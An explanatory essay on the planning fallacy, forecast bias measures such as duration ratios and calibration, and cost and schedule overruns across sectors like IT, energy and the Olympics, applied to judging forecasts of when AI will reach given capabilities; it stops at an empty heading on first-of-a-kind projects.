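# The planning fallacy and forecast bias across technology sectors, and how to use them to judge AI timelines

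## What the planning fallacy is and how forecast bias is measured

The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own project to go as planned while knowing that most similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in the 1970s, and it is now a standard explanation for late software, railways and dissertations. Forecasts about technology in general, however, err in both directions, depending on the industry, the forecaster and what is being forecast. Both bodies of evidence bear on AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, because they can help show in which direction and by how much similar forecasts have missed.

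Kahneman's own example is a textbook project in Israel in the 1970s, for which he put together a team to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. According to his account in *Beware the 'inside view'*, the team met every Friday for about a year and had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. He then asked all the members to write down privately how long they would need to get a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

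Then he asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said about 40 percent had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. He rated this team a little below average. Yet his own estimate, given minutes earlier, had agreed with everyone else's.

The team discussed this briefly and carried on. The book took eight more years, and nobody ever used it. By the time it was finished, Kahneman had left the country and the ministry had lost interest.

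The match between Fox's seven to ten years and the actual eight proves little, since Kahneman calls it a fluke and the data were one man's recollections. Fox's two forecasts of the same thing are more interesting. Within a few minutes, and without learning anything new, he went from roughly two years to seven or more because he was answering a different question.

### Inside view and outside view

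In *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report published as a paper in 1979, Kahneman and Tversky explained the gap by distinguishing two kinds of information. Singular information describes the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information describes how similar cases turned out, such as how well novels of that type usually sell. They argued that people rely heavily on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable. They called forecasting from the details of the case an "internal approach" and forecasting from the record of similar cases an "external approach". These later became known as the inside view and the outside view. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo attributed over-optimistic forecasts to an inside view that ties predictions to plans and scenarios.

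Kahneman and Tversky explain mostly with arithmetic why the inside view produces dates that are too early. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, so the planner leaves it out. But if there are ten possible mishaps, each with an independent 10 percent chance of happening, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. A delay is therefore nearly twice as likely as finishing on time. Few surprises bring an opening date forward, so forecasts are usually too early rather than too late. Adding a margin for delays rarely helps enough, because people start from their original estimate and don't move far from it.

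A forecaster taking the outside view picks a reference class, the set of past cases with which to compare the new one, instead of listing possible mishaps. The forecaster then looks up the base rate, which is how often or by how much something happened in that class. Fox's 40 percent failure rate and his seven to ten years are rough base rates. Bent Flyvbjerg (2022), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, points out that the completion times of finished projects already include the effects of whatever went wrong, even things no planner would have thought to list. One drawback is that somebody has to choose the class. Another, which matters for AI, is that a forecast built from precedent may miss an outcome that lies outside all precedent, as Flyvbjerg (2006) concedes in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* while arguing for the method.

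*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) gives the usual definition of the planning fallacy: a confident belief that one's own project will proceed as planned, held "even while knowing that the vast majority of similar projects have run late". The definition requires both the belief and the knowledge, so a late project isn't enough. On a strict reading, Fox was the only member of the curriculum team who committed the fallacy when they first gave their estimates, because the others didn't know how such teams usually fared. The definition fits the others better after he told them and they went on regardless. A contractor who quotes a false date to win a job isn't committing the fallacy, because he doesn't believe the date.

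Kahneman and Tversky's original evidence for the planning fallacy was limited to the well-known habits of scientists and writers, plus one study of engineers who underestimated how long power-station repairs would take. Seventeen years later, Buehler and colleagues still found little research on the subject, so they ran their own experiments.

The term has also broadened. Kahneman and Tversky wrote about time and mentioned cost only in passing. In 2003 Lovallo and Kahneman, writing in the *Harvard Business Review*, used it for a tendency to underestimate costs, completion times and risks and to overestimate benefits. Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein later proposed "planning fallacy writ large" to distinguish this wider idea from the original, but *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018) uses the short name for the wide meaning. A paper that reports strong evidence for "the planning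 fallacy" may therefore cover only budgets, not dates. The narrow sense fits AI timelines because they forecast dates.

### Bias, scatter and calibration

In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told Nesterak that bias is the average of the errors and noise is their variability. Flyvbjerg argued in 2006 that if bad data or crude models were the only causes of error, forecast errors would centre near zero. An average well away from zero means that something else is pushing the forecasts in one direction.

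A convenient measure for dates is the duration ratio, which is the actual time taken divided by the predicted time. A ratio of 1 is a perfect forecast. A ratio above 1 means the event came later than predicted, and below 1 means it came sooner. As an example, two invented planners, Ann and Ben, forecast the same four projects.

| Project | Ann's forecast (months) | Ben's forecast (months) | Actual (months) | Ann's ratio | Ben's ratio |
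|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Survey | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Laboratory | 6 | 12 | 9 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Bridge | 10 | 18 | 20 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Ann is biased because her dates are all too early, by four and a half months on average. Ben's errors cancel exactly, so he has no bias when it is measured in months. But Ann put the four projects in the right order, while Ben wrongly expected the survey to finish before the website. Kahneman and Tversky measure this ability to rank projects with the index 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of pairs that the forecaster ordered correctly. It is 0 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect ranking. Ann ordered all six pairs correctly and scores 1, while Ben ordered five correctly and scores 0.67.

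Squaring the errors shows how bias and scatter add up:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

Ann's total is 31.5, of which 20.25 is bias and 11.25 scatter. Ben's is 9.5, all of it scatter. Ben's raw forecasts are better, but anyone who knows Ann's record can multiply her forecasts by 1.75, her average ratio, and reduce her total to about 2.4. No multiplier would improve Ben's forecasts. Fitting Ann's correction to the same four projects exaggerates the improvement, so a fair test would use new ones. Real forecasters can resemble Ann. Buehler and colleagues found that students' predictions of when they would hand in a thesis were too early on average, but the students who predicted longer did take longer.

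Measuring bias is useful because a forecast that is wrong in a known direction still carries information, which a correction can recover. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, a 2026 paper, divides differences in accuracy between AI language models' forecasts into bias, noise and information, where information is how far a forecast responds to things that bear on the outcome. A forecaster who gives the same average figure every time can have no bias and no noise, but those forecasts are useless for telling one case from another.

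One problem with the ratio is that it depends on when you start counting. The curriculum team's central guess was two years and the work took eight, a ratio of 4. If you include the year already spent, the team predicted three years and took nine, a ratio of 3. It makes sense to count from the day of the forecast, because nobody needs to predict time that has already passed.

Forecast bias also depends on what kind of time is being predicted. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, distinguish the time people spend working on a task from the time until they finish it, which includes interruptions, competing jobs and procrastination. Predictions of finishing time appear to be more biased. A record of working hours is therefore a poor guide to how far to move a forecast completion date.

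Averaging ratios can also mislead. A forecast that was twice too long (0.5) and one that was twice too short (2) should cancel out, but their mean is 1.25, which looks like a bias. The median of many ratios is safer. The most serious problem is that projects that never finish have no ratio. Leaving out the 40 percent of Fox's teams that gave up makes the record look better than a new team's prospects.

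Calibration is measured separately, by comparing stated confidence with outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if things she calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time, or if her 80 percent ranges contain the truth about 80 percent of the time. Kahneman and Tversky reviewed studies in which people gave ranges they were 98 percent sure of. The truth should have fallen outside those ranges 2 percent of the time, but it typically did so more than 25 percent of the time. Professionals do badly too. Flyvbjerg cites a study in which finance chiefs of large American companies gave 80 percent ranges for the next year's stock-market return, and 67 percent of the actual returns fell outside them.

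The exception in Kahneman and Tversky's review was weather forecasters, whose ranges for the next day's temperature contained the actual temperature about as often as they said they would. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to repetition and prompt feedback. People forecasting the arrival of a new technology get very little of either, so there is some reason to distrust a narrow range around an AI date even when nothing suggests that its midpoint is too early or too late. Judging whether a forecaster is calibrated requires many forecasts, because a single arrival can't settle it.

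### Too early and too late

Most of this literature calls a forecast of early completion "optimistic". The word suits projects, since everyone involved wants them finished, but it can mislead about causes. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) warn in *Time Predictions* that people who make overoptimistic predictions are not necessarily optimistic by nature.

The word "optimistic" is ambiguous when applied to AI forecasts. It can describe an enthusiast who expects a powerful system by 2028, or someone who fears such a system and trusts that it is fifty years away. Yet the enthusiast's error would be a date that is too early, while the other person's would be a date that is too late. An early date doesn't necessarily reflect hope either, since a person may predict 2028 out of fear.

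The terms "too early" and "too late" avoid these problems. A forecast is too early if its date falls before the event (a duration ratio above 1) and too late if its date falls after it (a ratio below 1). For example, if someone predicted in 2010 that a machine would do a certain job by 2030, and a machine did it in 2020, the forecast was too late, with a ratio of 0.5. If the date passes without the event, the forecast was too early, but the ratio so far is only a minimum.

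### Four things a forecast can be about

The claim that AI will do the work of a junior software engineer by 2029 could be any of four forecasts.

A company that predicts when it will finish a system is forecasting its own project. It has a plan, a team, a budget and some control over the result. This is the situation Kahneman and Tversky described.

An outsider who says that someone will have built such a system by 2029 is forecasting the arrival of a technology. This forecast isn't based on a plan, and the technology may require discoveries that nobody can schedule. Kahneman and Tversky's example of this kind of forecast was predicting when an effective cure for leukemia would be found.

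The claim may also rest on a cost or performance trend. For example, a forecaster may project from past gains that scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for testing AI systems) will reach a certain level by 2029. Errors in such forecasts are usually given as levels rather than dates, but a level error can be converted into a date error. If a price halves every year and the forecast for a given year was four times too high, the price reached the forecast level two years earlier than predicted.

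Or the claim may be that by 2029 employers will be using such systems in place of junior engineers. That depends on budgets, habits, law and trust as much as on the technology. There can be a wide gap between capability (what a system can do in a test) and deployment (its use at scale), and a forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about the other.

Kahneman and Tversky doubted that an outside view could be applied to all of these. They listed the leukemia cure and the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 among problems that are "essentially unique", with little or no relevant record to consult. But the same report contains a way around this difficulty. They noted that development projects in different technologies may be hard to compare by absolute cost but easier to compare by percentage overrun, which reflects how realistic the planning was. The duration ratio allows the same kind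 of comparison for dates. We have no sample of past leukemia cures, but we do have many old forecasts of when some technology would arrive, and we can calculate a ratio for each one whose event has since happened.

Those ratios are useful for correcting a forecast only if they come from forecasts of the same type. Past errors differ in both size and direction among forecasts of projects, arrivals, trends and adoption, so a correction that suits a company's launch date may move a trend forecast the wrong way.

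## Decide whether the planning fallacy applies

Correcting a forecast for the planning fallacy makes sense only if the forecast resembles those in which psychologists have found the fallacy. The fullest early evidence comes from five studies that Buehler and colleagues ran with university students. In four of them, students predicted when they would finish their own work, and in the fifth they predicted when somebody else would finish.

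### Students and their deadlines

Interviewers phoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis and asked each one when it would be ready to submit. They also asked for a date assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could. Among the 33 students who had finished when the records closed two semesters later, the best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but the theses took an average of 55.5 days. Only 29.7 percent of all 37 students finished by their best-estimate date, and only 48.7 percent finished by their worst-case date.

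Predicted and actual times had a correlation of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). The worst-case dates were about two weeks later than the best estimates and so had much less bias, but they were no more accurate. They missed by 23.2 days on average, and the best estimates missed by 22.6.

A thesis is a large and unfamiliar job, so Buehler and colleagues next asked 104 students to name one school task and one other task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they meant to finish within a week. Almost half of the tasks were unfinished after a week. Some students knew that the researchers would check their accuracy, yet they predicted dates just as early as everyone else's, so the students probably weren't naming early dates to impress someone. They also seem to have believed their dates, because on average they were 74 percent sure of meeting them for school tasks and 70 percent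 for the others.

Sixty-two of these students had an outside deadline for the school task. On average, the deadline was 12.9 days away, and the students expected to need 5.9 days but took 11.0. Their finishing times correlated strongly with the deadlines (0.82), but their predictions correlated only weakly (0.23). Assuming that each student would finish near the deadline would have given better forecasts than the students' own predictions.

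| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Duration ratio | Finished by predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 1.6 | 29.7% |
| School task | 5.8 | 10.7 | 1.8 | 37.1% |
| Other task | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 42.5% |
| School project, thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.2 | 43.6% |
| Computer tutorial, no prompting | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 29.3% |

Each ratio is the average actual time divided by the average predicted time. The averages in the first four rows leave out tasks that students hadn't finished by the last check, so the true delays were somewhat longer.

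In the think-aloud study, 78 students recorded their thoughts aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average, 71 percent of a student's remarks were about plans for doing the work, 3 percent were about problems that might come up, and 7 percent were about past experience, mostly past successes. Yet when the researchers asked, most of the students could describe a project they had finished late. In a separate classroom survey, students said they had finished 68 percent of their earlier projects later than expected. So the students had the relevant knowledge but predicted as if they didn't, as the definition of the planning fallacy requires.

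If people neglect their past when making predictions, reminding them of it might help. Buehler and colleagues tested this with 123 students who had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. A computer secretly logged when they finished. Students who first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work still made predictions that were a day too early on average, compared with 1.3 days for students who got no reminder. A third group also worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, then wrote a plausible story, based on past experience, in which that happened. Their predictions and finishing times both averaged 7.0 days.

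The exercise removed the bias but did not make the predictions more accurate. The average miss was 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 without any reminder, because students were now as likely to guess too late as too early. This would have helped someone planning around all forty students more than it helped any one student, since errors in both directions partly cancel.

### Predicting for someone else

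In the last study, another 123 students acted as observers, each predicting when one of the students who got no reminder would finish the tutorial. Each observer saw that student's deadline and prediction, along with the student's thoughts while predicting, account of past finishing times, or both. The observers' predictions averaged 8.5 days, which was 1.7 days too late, whereas the students' own predictions averaged 1.3 days too early. The observers' average error in either direction was larger, at 2.7 days against 1.8, though that difference could be due to chance.

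About half of the observers mentioned the student's past record, compared with 2 percent of the students. But observers who saw only the student's plans also overestimated the completion time, predicting 8.0 days, so the record can't be the whole explanation. Observers were also about four times as likely as students to mention possible obstacles. Buehler and colleagues suggest that people judging someone else's date look for reasons to doubt it, while the person who set the date focuses on how to meet it.

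They did not expect observers to always predict too late a date. An observer who relies on past cases will predict too early a date when the current task goes worse than those cases did. Observers can also be too hopeful about other people, so an outsider's forecast isn't necessarily reliable. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reports that online prediction markets, where people trade on the chance of an event, overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. The same paper cites research in which students' peers predicted their exam scores more accurately than the students did, because the peers gave more weight to past achievement than to aspiration. Peers may do better than markets because they know each other's records, which strangers in a market may not.

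### Why the dates are too early

Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people commit the planning fallacy because they focus on the plan and neglect past cases. The think-aloud recordings fit this explanation well. The tutorial study supports it less than it first appears, because only 12.5 percent of the students whose bias disappeared mentioned past experience in their notes. Those students' predictions also weren't reliably related to their usual finishing times. Buehler and colleagues concede that writing a more pessimistic story may have been enough to remove the bias, whether or not the story drew on past experience.

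Alternatively, people may look at past delays but explain them away. An academic who blames last weekend's unfinished work on a visit from the in-laws can expect to finish everything this weekend, when the in-laws are away. In the think-aloud study, students explained one of their own late projects and one of a friend's. Independent raters judged the reasons students gave for their own delays to be more temporary and more specific to that project than the reasons they gave for their friends' delays. But the students chose which delays to describe, so they may have picked real flukes.

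Motivation may matter too, since people usually want to finish soon. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that predictions tend to be too late when running over has unpleasant consequences, such as angry customers waiting for food. The tutorial students faced almost no consequences for missing their own date as long as they met the deadline, and they may have enjoyed being optimistic. The observers had no stake in an early finish, so their later dates fit this explanation. But those dates fit the other two explanations equally well, so the gap between students and observers doesn't support one over the others.

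The memory explanation holds that people do consult the past but remember tasks as shorter than they were. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, studied tasks lasting between 1 and 15 minutes. In both memory and prediction, people overestimated the duration of tasks of less than two minutes and underestimated the duration of long ones.

Better evidence comes from experiments that corrected people's beliefs about how long a task had taken. Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008), in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, told students how long they had taken on an earlier paper-counting or essay-writing task before they predicted their time on a similar one. In a third experiment, people at places such as fast food restaurants and video arcades learned how long others had taken on average. Predictions became more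 accurate in all three experiments. This fits the idea that people use past durations when they know them accurately, although a figure given just before a prediction is also hard to ignore.

The memory explanation fits longer work poorly. In *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days*, students on an introductory programming course overestimated the time they had spent on assignments 79 percent of the time, usually by 45 percent or more. People who remember work as longer than it was should predict finishing later than they do. Similarly, the tutorial students recalled usually finishing about a day before a deadline but finished the tutorial several days ahead, so relying on memory would have made their predictions too late. Faulty memory may explain errors on tasks of a few minutes, but there is little reason to think it explains errors in plans that cover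 years.

### Short tasks and reversed questions

People do not always underestimate how long work will take. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found no general tendency to predict too high or too low across the studies they reviewed, and the typical error was 20 to 30 percent. Predictions for small software tasks were unbiased or too high, but software projects of at least 100 work hours had a median overrun of about 20 percent.

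They offer two reasons why everyday experience seems worse than this. First, laboratory tasks are short and rarely run into surprises. Second, outside the laboratory, people tend to start the projects they have underestimated and drop the ones they have judged realistically. Someone who knows how long it takes to repaint kitchen cabinets, for example, may decide not to do it. The projects people finish are therefore a biased sample of those they considered.

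The link between size and overrun is also partly a statistical illusion. Suppose ten equally able workers do the same job and all predict 100 hours, but some are lucky and take 80 while others take 120. An analyst who sorts the jobs by actual time will find that the "large" ones were all underestimated and the "small" ones overestimated. In Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's comparison of 13 studies, all seven that measured size by actual time or cost found that larger projects were more underestimated, while those that used predicted time or cost found little or no underestimation of larger projects.

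Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher sets the size of the task, such as by giving people thicker or thinner stacks of paper to count. The effect still appears in these experiments, but only for small tasks, and nobody knows how much it contributes to overruns on large projects. The error also doesn't change direction at a fixed length. In one experiment, people reproduced time intervals by pressing a key. They underestimated an interval of 847 milliseconds when it was the longest in the set, and overestimated it a week later when it was the shortest.

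People can finish even a short task late if they have plenty of time to put it off. The tutorial took only about an hour, yet students with a week or two to do it finished more than a day later than they had predicted.

A new tool can also bring the bias back into short tasks. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) compared one group's predictions with another group's actual times. Predicted and actual times did not differ significantly for people working alone, but people using AI took almost a minute longer than predicted. The AI saved them about 26 seconds on difficult tasks but no time on easy ones.

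The wording of the question can also change the result. Researchers usually ask how long a given amount of work will take, and the answers make large tasks look relatively quick. Halkjelsvik, Jørgensen and Teigen, in *To Read Two Pages, I Need 5 Minutes*, asked instead how much work would fit into a given time, and the pattern reversed. Students expected to read four pages in five minutes, or 0.8 a minute, but only ten pages in thirty minutes, or about 0.3 a minute. *Productivity forecasts depend on whether you focus on work completed* (Fradera, 2011) reports that the researchers also described a real past software project to 94 IT professionals. Those asked about 20 hours of work thought a developer would complete about 20 percent of the project, while those asked about 100 hours said about 50 percent, which implies half the speed.

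Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik, in *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, connect this effect with anchoring, the pull of a number that people have just seen. Anchoring can be strong even when the number is absurd. In an experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, software professionals gave a median estimate of 160 hours for a task. Others, who heard that the customer expected 800 hours, said 300. Those who heard four hours said 60, although the researchers had told them to disregard the customer's figure.

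Forecasts about AI come in both wordings: "When will AI be able to do this job?" and "What will AI be able to do by the end of next year?" The experiments give a reason not to treat answers to the two questions as interchangeable, but they were about people's working speed, so they can't show how much answers about AI would differ.

### Remedies that people have tested

The most convincing remedy is to give people measured times before they predict, as Roy and colleagues did. This made predictions more accurate, whereas Buehler and colleagues' story-writing exercise removed the bias without improving accuracy. Asking for a worst-case date had much the same effect as the exercise.

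Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen note that, in software, splitting a task into parts tends to raise the total estimate. This helps if the original estimate was too low but hurts if it was already too high. But Carney (2023) reports in a conference poster that listing a task's parts increased time estimates only when people saw the uncertainty as a matter of chance. Carney left it to later work to test whether this brings predictions closer to actual completion times.

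Wiese and colleagues tested whether people predict more realistic dates with backward planning, in which they start from the finished task and work back through the steps. Like splitting, this method bases the forecast on the plan and adds no information about similar projects.

Listing reasons for failure is a popular suggestion with weaker support. Sanna and Schwarz (2004) reported that students overcame the planning fallacy by listing reasons they might do badly in an upcoming exam. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues could not replicate the result in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (2018).

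### A test for a forecast

The first question is whether the forecaster is predicting their own work. If not, the experiments give no reason to move the date later. Observers in the tutorial study predicted dates that were too late on average, while traders in prediction markets have been too optimistic, so you can't tell the direction of the error just from knowing that an outsider made the forecast.

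When people forecast their own work, whether the planning fallacy applies also depends on how long the task is. A programmer's estimate for a ten-minute fix needs no upward correction and may already be too high. For a completion date, calendar time matters as well as working hours, because a small job spread over a month leaves plenty of room for delay.

The next question is whether someone gains from an early date. The planning fallacy is an honest mistake and can occur without such a gain, but a gain makes optimistic dates more likely. It can also lead people to understate time or cost on purpose, which calls for a correction in the same direction. If the forecaster would suffer for being late, the date may already include a generous margin.

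Suppose an AI laboratory forecasts in a published roadmap that in two years it will have a system that can do a junior engineer's job. The laboratory is predicting its own work, and two years is long enough for training runs to fail, hardware to arrive late and staff to leave. An early date may also attract investors and recruits. The roadmap meets all three conditions, so its date is more likely to be too early than too late. The students' ratios of 1.2 to 1.8 are a poor guide to how much to correct the date, because they come from tasks that took days or weeks rather than a large technical project.

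Suppose an independent researcher predicts that some laboratory will have such a system in two years. The forecast covers a long period, and the researcher may gain attention by predicting an early date, but it fails on the first question because the researcher has no project to finish. It also concerns a different event, the first success at any laboratory, which can happen even if all the other laboratories are late.

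If five laboratories all plan to finish in two years, and each has a 30 percent chance of doing so (roughly the thesis students' success rate), the probability that at least one finishes on time is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 percent, assuming their chances are independent. Most of the roadmaps would be too early, but a forecast that the technology would arrive within two years would probably be right. Real laboratories share suppliers, methods and unsolved problems, so their delays tend to coincide and the true probability would be lower.

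Some outside forecasts are adjusted versions of a company's own roadmap. When an analyst takes the company's date and adds six months, the anchoring experiments suggest that the adjustment will be too small. It is better to find out where such a date came from and apply the three questions to the original forecaster.

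## Check a project plan against overruns in its sector

Records of large projects are a better guide to how late an AI laboratory's roadmap may run than experiments with students are. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues at Oxford and Copenhagen probably have the largest collection, with more than 16,000 projects. Most of their published figures measure cost, so the figures are more useful for seeing which kinds of project go wrong than for predicting a delay.

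*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) gives cost overruns for 11,011 projects of 23 types. The table below shows 14 of those types. Its last column comes from a slightly different version of the database, which *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2024) used to compare the Olympic Games with other projects.

| Project type | Projects | Mean cost overrun | More than 50% over budget | On or under budget (2024 version) |
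|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% | 61% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 8% | 4% | 63% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% | 45% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% | 42% |
| Fossil-fuel power | 136 | 18% | 15% | 44% |
| Mining | 886 | 27% | 17% | 51% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% | 29% |
| Defence | 115 | 52% | 20% | 49% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% | 9% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% | 59% |
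| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% | 26% (all dams) |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% | 3% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% | 0% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% | 9% |

The two versions differ little. Wind power, for example, had a mean overrun of 13 percent in 2024.

An overrun here is the amount by which the actual cost, excluding inflation, exceeds the estimate at the final investment decision, when the owner commits to building. Overruns would be larger if measured from an earlier estimate, such as a feasibility study. If a company publishes a roadmap before approving the money for its later stages, the roadmap is closer to a feasibility study than to a final budget, so the table may understate the project's likely overrun.

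The researchers used owners' accounts, auditors' reports and academic studies, and left out interviews and newspaper stories. They point out that owners who keep good records and share them probably run their projects better than most, so overruns in general may be worse than those in the sample.

One published dispute about these data concerns the Olympics. Preuss, who studies the economics of the Games, found that every organising committee since 1972 had balanced its budget. Budzier and Flyvbjerg reply that his figures left out investments such as venues. A committee can balance its own budget while the city overspends on stadiums, so both findings can be true. In 2023 Preuss and a co-author, working from more sources, agreed that every Games had gone over budget. Researchers still dispute the size of the overruns and the reasons for them.

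### The fat tail in IT

IT projects in the table met their budgets almost as often as solar projects did, but their mean overrun was 73 percent because 18 percent of them went more than 50 percent over budget. Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner put the average overrun of those projects at 447 percent in a book reviewed in strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* Those projects add about 80 percentage points to the mean (0.18 × 447), so the other 82 percent must have averaged about 9 percent under budget.

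*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and three co-authors, tested whether IT differs from the other 22 types in this respect. They fitted probability distributions to the overruns of each type and compared how quickly the large ones become rare. They classified the types with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a project costs more than *x* times its estimate is

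P(actual ÷ estimate > *x*) = (*x*₀ ÷ *x*)^α, for *x* above *x*₀

The tail begins at *x*₀, and the tail exponent α sets how fast it thins out. A low exponent means a fat tail, where extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the average. IT was the only project type with an exponent of 1 or less. Percival puts it at 0.92 in *When IT Projects Go Wild*.

With an exponent of 0.92, doubling the cost ratio multiplies the probability of reaching at least that ratio by 2^−0.92, or 0.53. If 10 percent of projects cost at least three times their estimates, about 5.3 percent cost at least six times their estimates and 2.8 percent at least twelve times. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found an exponent of 2.63 for a group of solar, wind, transmission and pipeline projects, which would reduce those last two shares to 1.6 percent and 0.3 percent.

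This is also why the average never settles. Sort the projects into those that cost three to six times their estimates, six to twelve times, twelve to twenty-four times, and so on. Each group has 0.53 times as many projects as the one before, but their cost ratios are twice as high, so it adds 1.06 times as much to the average. The additions keep growing, and the total has no limit. In a real sample, the average jumps each time a bigger overrun turns up, and collecting more projects doesn't fix this. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) lists casualties in major earthquakes and pandemics among other quantities that can behave this way.

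The average overrun can't literally be infinite, because funding eventually runs out. In an earlier analysis, *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) fitted the same kind of curve to 4,677 IT projects and got a milder result, an exponent of about 1.3. (They print 2.3 because their formula gives the density at each cost ratio instead of the chance of exceeding it, which raises the exponent by one.) With an exponent of 1.3, the average does settle as more projects are added, but slowly. The exponent fell below 1 only when they fitted the curve to just the projects that cost at least seven times their budgets.

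The most extreme case in that sample was a small workflow project that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. Huge ratios are more likely when the estimate is tiny, although Flyvbjerg's group report that the fat tails appear across project sizes. The sample leaves out abandoned projects because organisations seldom track their final cost.

Whichever exponent is right, IT's 73 percent is a poor correction for any single budget, because it is far too large for the typical project and far too small for the worst overruns. A planner would do better to assume the estimate is roughly right and ask separately whether the organisation could survive the one case in five or six where it is badly wrong.

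### Delays

Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2012), in *Overspend?*, studied the costs and schedules of 1,355 public-sector IT projects with an average initial budget of $130 million. The typical project had no cost overrun but took 24 percent longer than planned. Among the 18 percent that went more than a quarter over budget, the median cost overrun was 130 percent, but the median delay was 41 percent.

Budzier and Flyvbjerg call these results preliminary. They also found that half of the projects had undergone budget cuts averaging 75 percent in the previous four years, so some may have kept to their original budgets only because their sponsors cut their funding.

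*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found a mean cost overrun of 27 percent in a similar sample of 1,471 projects, mostly from American public agencies. This sample had a worse tail. One project in six was an outlier, and the outliers averaged 200 percent over budget and almost 70 percent late.

Older studies of software mostly give figures close to the 24 percent. In three that Flyvbjerg and colleagues reviewed in 2022, the average delay was 22 or 23 percent. In a fourth, which covered 106 projects at a single company, projects took twice as long as estimated on average. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also report that delays in some of the projects they studied themselves had a fat tail, so a very long delay is possible even when the typical delay is small.

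These figures are much less alarming than those in the Chaos reports, a well-known series from the research firm Standish Group. According to Budzier and Flyvbjerg, Standish found almost no successes among projects costing more than $6 million. Other researchers looked for such widespread failure in surveys and case studies, did not find it, and criticised Standish for opaque data collection. Eveleens and Verhoef argued in 2010 that adopting Standish's definitions of success and failure harms an organisation. This is plausible, since judging managers by their first estimate encourages them to pad it.

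The surveys that found smaller overruns have a weakness too. In one, professionals reported overruns of about 7 percent in two out of three projects, but *Double Whammy* (2013), another paper by Budzier and Flyvbjerg, notes that the survey's design encouraged them to take a favourable view.

Overruns in energy projects vary widely by technology. Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu of Boston University studied 662 projects built between 1936 and 2024 in 83 countries. According to Hurley's account of the 2025 study for the university, the average project cost 40 percent more than planned and took almost two years longer. Power Magazine's *Beyond Traditional Controls* reports that nuclear plants went 102.5 percent over budget on average, hydropower 36.7 percent, geothermal 20.7 percent and fossil-fuel plants 9.7 percent. Solar projects averaged 2.2 percent under budget and transmission projects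 3.6 percent under. Hydrogen and carbon-capture projects, which are newer, had significant cost and time overruns.

The technologies rank in much the same order as in Flyvbjerg's table, which is reassuring because a different team compiled the data, though some projects appear in both collections. The sizes of the overruns agree less well, with hydropower's about half Flyvbjerg's figure for hydroelectric dams. The 40 percent average depends heavily on the mix of projects, and only nuclear exceeds it in that ranking. *An international comparative assessment of construction cost overruns for electricity infrastructure*, an earlier study of 401 projects by Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent, reports an average of 66.3 percent. It makes more sense to compare a plan with past projects that used the same technology than with an average for all energy projects.

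The next table gives these delays as duration ratios.

| Projects | Duration ratio | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | about 1 | average |
| Public-sector IT | 1.24 | typical project |
| Public-sector IT, more than 25% over budget | 1.41 | median |
| Geothermal power | 1.59 | average |
| Nuclear power | 1.64 | average |
| IT, worst sixth by cost | almost 1.7 | average |
| Software at one company | 2.0 | average |

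You can't work out a project's delay from its cost overrun. Geothermal projects had modest cost overruns and long delays, while the typical public IT project was late but didn't cost more than planned. The Olympics are the extreme case because their opening date is fixed. Organizers spend more when problems arise, and the only delay on record is Tokyo's pandemic postponement. A technology company that has promised a date can also pay more to meet it, or release something weaker than it promised. If it releases a weaker product, the forecast date will look accurate unless the forecast also said what the product would be able to do.

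### First-of-a-kind projects

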